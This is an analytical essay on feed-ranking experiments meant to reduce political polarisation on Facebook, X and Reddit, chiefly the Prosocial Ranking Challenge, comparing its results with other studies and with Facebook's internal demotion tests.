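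| Promote bridging, demote toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would probably value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |
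| All five together | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** |

The two bridging rankers used scores from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that makes software for detecting toxic comments. Suppose one post averages 0.7 on the good qualities and 0.5 on the bad ones, while another averages 0.6 and 0.2. The ranker that only promotes bridging ranks the first post higher. The ranker that also demotes toxic posts subtracts the bad average from the good one, which gives 0.2 and 0.4, so it ranks the second post higher.

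Each ranker relied on proxies, and some were poor. The researchers dropped a score for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. For diverse approval, they had a language model estimate how much an average Democrat and an average Republican would value each post, and used the lower of the two estimates. They did not systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions, so this ranker's weak result may reflect poor estimates more than a problem with ranking by approval from both sides.

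### Who took part

About 255,000 people began the screening questionnaire. About 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 of them kept it for at least a week and entered the final sample. The researchers received 5,700 responses to a survey just before the November election and 3,739 to another in January.

Such losses would bias the comparison if, for example, the most annoyed people had left one group but not the other. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed a later survey. The losses still limit who the results apply to, because people who keep a research extension for months for a few dollars may not be typical users.

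The sample also leaned left: 62% identified as Democrats or as closer to the Democrats. Polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032). But reported experience fell by 0.050 among Democrats and only 0.015 among the rest, so a politically balanced sample would probably have shown a slightly smaller overall fall in experience.

The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants who opened Facebook on their phones saw its normal feed, which diluted the treatment. Stray and colleagues expect that changing phone feeds too would have a larger effect. That seems likely, but they couldn't test it.

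The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The rankers started on different dates between early September and late October, so people had used them for about three to four months by the last survey.

### What changed

The polarisation index combines the gap in warmth towards the two parties with the gap in how comfortable people feel about having friends from each. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap in warmth alone fell by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, which was not quite statistically significant.

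Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for decades, so the rankers undid about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it was, because the rankers closed less than 4% of participants' average gap of about 40 points.

The experience index combines people's answers about whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. It fell by 0.038. Because the index includes both good and bad experiences, the drop could reflect fewer good ones or more bad ones.

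The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If a ranking had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test by luck. A common and strict remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by ten. The fall in experience passes this stricter test but the fall in polarisation doesn't, so the evidence that the rankers made people's experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

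That correction may be too strict for the polarisation result, because four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and all five estimates were in that direction. But all five rankers were compared with the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation.

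Wellbeing did not detectably change, with an estimated effect of −0.003 and a margin from about −0.04 to +0.03. A gain as large as the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook is therefore unlikely, but a small gain or loss is still possible. Empathy for the other side, news knowledge and support for political violence didn't change significantly either. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

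In the main results, participants spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, which are changes of 12 to 22 seconds. The extension couldn't measure phone use, so some people may have moved a little of their scrolling between devices.

These figures are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to the figures for the two bridging rankers alone. The separate results for the five rankers average a gain of only about 0.13 minutes on X, so the paper may contain an error. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because four of the five rankers increased time on X, two of them significantly, though diverse approval cut it by half a minute.

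Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to do some good without losing engagement, because its current ranking isn't necessarily the best even for its own business. The increase on X supports this, at least for some rankers. On Facebook, four of the five rankers lowered time spent, so its managers would have had a commercial reason to reject them.

### Choosing between two rankers

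Two of the rankers reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. The one that added news reduced it by 0.044, and the one that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. But the news ranker also worsened users' reported experience by 0.068. The other ranker worsened it by an estimated 0.016, which could easily have been due to chance.

Taken at face value, these figures mean adding news improves polarisation by an extra 0.002 standard deviations and worsens experience by an extra 0.052. Somebody who cares only about these two outcomes should choose the news ranker only if a standard deviation of polarisation matters more than 26 times as much to them as one of experience. Hardly anyone would weight polarisation that heavily, and a difference of 0.002 is far too small to distinguish from chance. An assembly could therefore prefer the bridging ranker to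 the news ranker without agreeing on weights. The difference in experience is only about twice its standard error on a rough calculation, so the assembly would want the experiment repeated before relying on it.

Comparing the news ranker with the existing feed is harder, because the news ranker improved polarisation by 0.044 but worsened experience by 0.068. It is better overall only if polarisation counts at least about 1.5 times as much as experience (0.068 ÷ 0.044). Nora might count polarisation double and choose the news ranker, while Leo counts the two equally and keeps the existing feed.

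Even exact weights might not settle whether the news ranker is better overall, because its measured effects have margins of error. If its true effects on polarisation and experience were both at the favourable ends of those margins, the ranker would be better even if polarisation had half the weight of experience. If both were at the unfavourable ends, it would be better only if polarisation had more than nine times the weight.

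The bridging ranker might also need weights. The test found "no significant loss" of experience, but the data are compatible with a loss of about 0.05, which is larger than the estimated gain on polarisation. An independent repeat would also be useful, because Jigsaw partly funded the tests of the two rankers that used its scores, and some of its staff are among the authors.

The experiment can't establish whether demoting toxic posts made the difference. The ranker that only promoted bridging had no significant effect, but its results weren't statistically distinguishable from those of the ranker that also demoted toxic posts.

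The news ranker was the only one of the five designed mainly to increase people's knowledge of the news, but it produced no detectable increase. If it had increased knowledge, its supporters could have argued that a better-informed public justified a less pleasant feed. Stray and colleagues don't know why it made people's experience worse, but they note that negative news can cause negative emotions.

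### Is less polarisation an improvement?

A gap between two ratings can shrink because the lower one rises or because the higher one falls. Suppose a Democrat rates her own party 80 and the Republicans 20. The gap falls from 60 to 55 if she raises the Republicans to 25, but it also falls to 55 if she lowers the Democrats to 75. In the second case, she thinks worse of her own party and no better of the Republicans.

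Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge seem to have warmed towards the other side by 0.025 standard deviations and cooled towards their own by 0.028, though neither change was significant by itself. About half the measured improvement therefore came from people thinking slightly less of their own side. This may be healthy if it makes them readier to criticise their own leaders, but it could also mean that they are becoming disillusioned with politics, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

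Many people want to reduce affective polarisation because they fear its effects, such as voters forgiving their own party for breaking democratic rules. Stray and colleagues cite research linking it to weaker support for democratic norms and to political violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for these links. For example, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) experimentally changed how people felt about the other party and found no resulting change in their support for democratic norms.

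The Challenge can't settle this dispute. It found no significant change in support for political violence (the estimate was slightly positive, at 0.020). But polarisation fell by only 0.027, so any resulting change in support for violence would probably have been too small to detect.

Some political theorists have a deeper objection. Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict is a permanent part of democratic politics, and that opponents should treat each other as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies. If so, a feed that smooths over real conflicts could do harm. If a party promises to annul a man's marriage, he has good reason to feel cold towards its voters, but the index records his coldness in the same way as a prejudice against strangers.

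The paper replies that disagreement and conflict are basic features of democracy, and that the aim is to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. This is close to Mouffe's aim. The paper's index also fits that aim in one respect, because none of its questions are about policy. The man could oppose the party's plans as strongly as ever and still become more comfortable having friends who vote for it.

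But a feeling thermometer can't distinguish contempt from justified anger. The researchers chose two other measures to represent constructive conflict, empathy for the other side and support for political violence, and neither changed detectably. Their reply justifies their aim better than it justifies using the index to measure it. The rise in general trust is more encouraging, because it is harder to explain as people merely losing faith in their own party.

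### Why other experiments found different effects

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change and got a clearer result in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

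The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, involving 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, one group had hostile posts pushed far down the page for a week, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Another group saw 23% more hostile posts, chosen to match their own politics. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site, explaining that removing posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

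People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler. Given the margins of error, each effect could be anywhere from just above zero to more than 4 points. In answers to short questions inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw extra ones. These emotional differences were no longer significant the day after the experiment ended.

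Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points is a change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other. Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but if about half of the 1.5 points came from people cooling on their own party, they warmed to the other by less than a point.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement either, but their experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter a great deal to X. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

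In other experiments, around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In separate tests they cut reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation.

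| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Time before the final survey | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological feed, fewer reshares, fewer like-minded sources or no political ads | Up to about three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm on or off | About seven weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | One week | About 2 points warmer or cooler towards the other party |
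| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 2024–25 | Five rankers on three platforms | Three to four months | Gap about 1.5 points smaller |

The null results are puzzling because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more hostile posts than a chronological feed did. One explanation is that a chronological feed also changes many other things. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the chronological feed in the Meta experiment reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. The effects of these changes could have cancelled each other out. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts that they expected to polarise people.

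Switching off an algorithm may also come too late to undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues studied political opinions as well as polarisation. About a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching them to the algorithm moved their opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% rather than 20% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. For people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

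Part of the reason is that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some people who saw them began following conservative activists. They still followed those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. The Meta experiments also turned off an algorithm that most participants had used for years, so their results don't show that it had never influenced anyone. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may differ from other users, so a typical new user's opinions might not shift in the same way.

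A company that monitored only affective polarisation would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect, even though people's opinions about a war and a former president were changing. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions may shift faster than deeper political loyalties. Whether this shift was for better or worse depends on one's politics, and no experiment could settle that question.

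Some effects may be too small for the experiments to detect. Gauthier and colleagues describe their null results on polarisation as precise, but the margins they report for several other outcomes are at least 0.06 standard deviations either way. An experiment with margins that wide would usually miss a change of 0.027. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues lasted only a week, so it can't show whether the effect it found lasts.

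Facebook also changed its normal feed during the 2020 experiments, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. A few days after the election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to secret scores for the quality of news publishers, according to the New York Times report *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). The change made mainstream outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages less so. For part of the study, the researchers were therefore comparing their alternatives with an unusually careful version of Facebook.

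None of these experiments shows what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects then, because users who are less hostile share fewer hostile posts, and because journalists and politicians adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Political parties told Facebook that they had turned to harsher attacks, which suggests that this second effect is real. But people can also adapt to the proxy. If a ranker rewards personal stories, a campaign can present its attacks as personal stories. An experiment can't detect this when almost nobody knows about the new ranking.

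### Posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook can run tests on a scale that outside researchers can't, and it can act on the results. In 2020 it asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. According to Roose and colleagues, who saw an internal summary, a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed.

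In early tests people saw fewer objectionable posts, as the team had hoped, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

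The report gives no figures for either effect, so the trade-off Facebook accepted between objectionable content and visits cannot be measured. The order of events shows that a fall in visits was enough to make the team look for a weaker version, even though the original had worked as designed. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changes its feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the newspaper had no power over such decisions. The first claim is compatible with what happened, since one consideration can decide a close case without being the only one.

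Despite the employees' disappointment, it is unclear whether the stronger version was better for users. People may have opened Facebook less because the feed had become duller or less useful, but they may also have been glad to lose a reason to check it every hour. Counting visits can't show which explanation is right. Facebook could have asked the people in the test how they felt about their feeds and their time, as the Challenge did.

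The question is also ambiguous. One person might choose "bad for the world" for a lie about discarded ballots, and another might choose it for an accurate report of a massacre, because the massacre was bad. A model trained on both answers would rank both the lie and the report lower. A company would need to ask people why they gave these answers before using them as a target.

Facebook employees had built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract floods of hateful comments. Two people told the newspaper that Facebook restricted the tool to groups after its policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that politics was the reason. He said that the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments, and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling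 it with abuse.

Rosen's objection is a good one, whatever the company's motives were. A short test can show that demoting hate bait reduces hateful comments, but it ends before people learn that they can make an opponent's article disappear by posting abuse under it.
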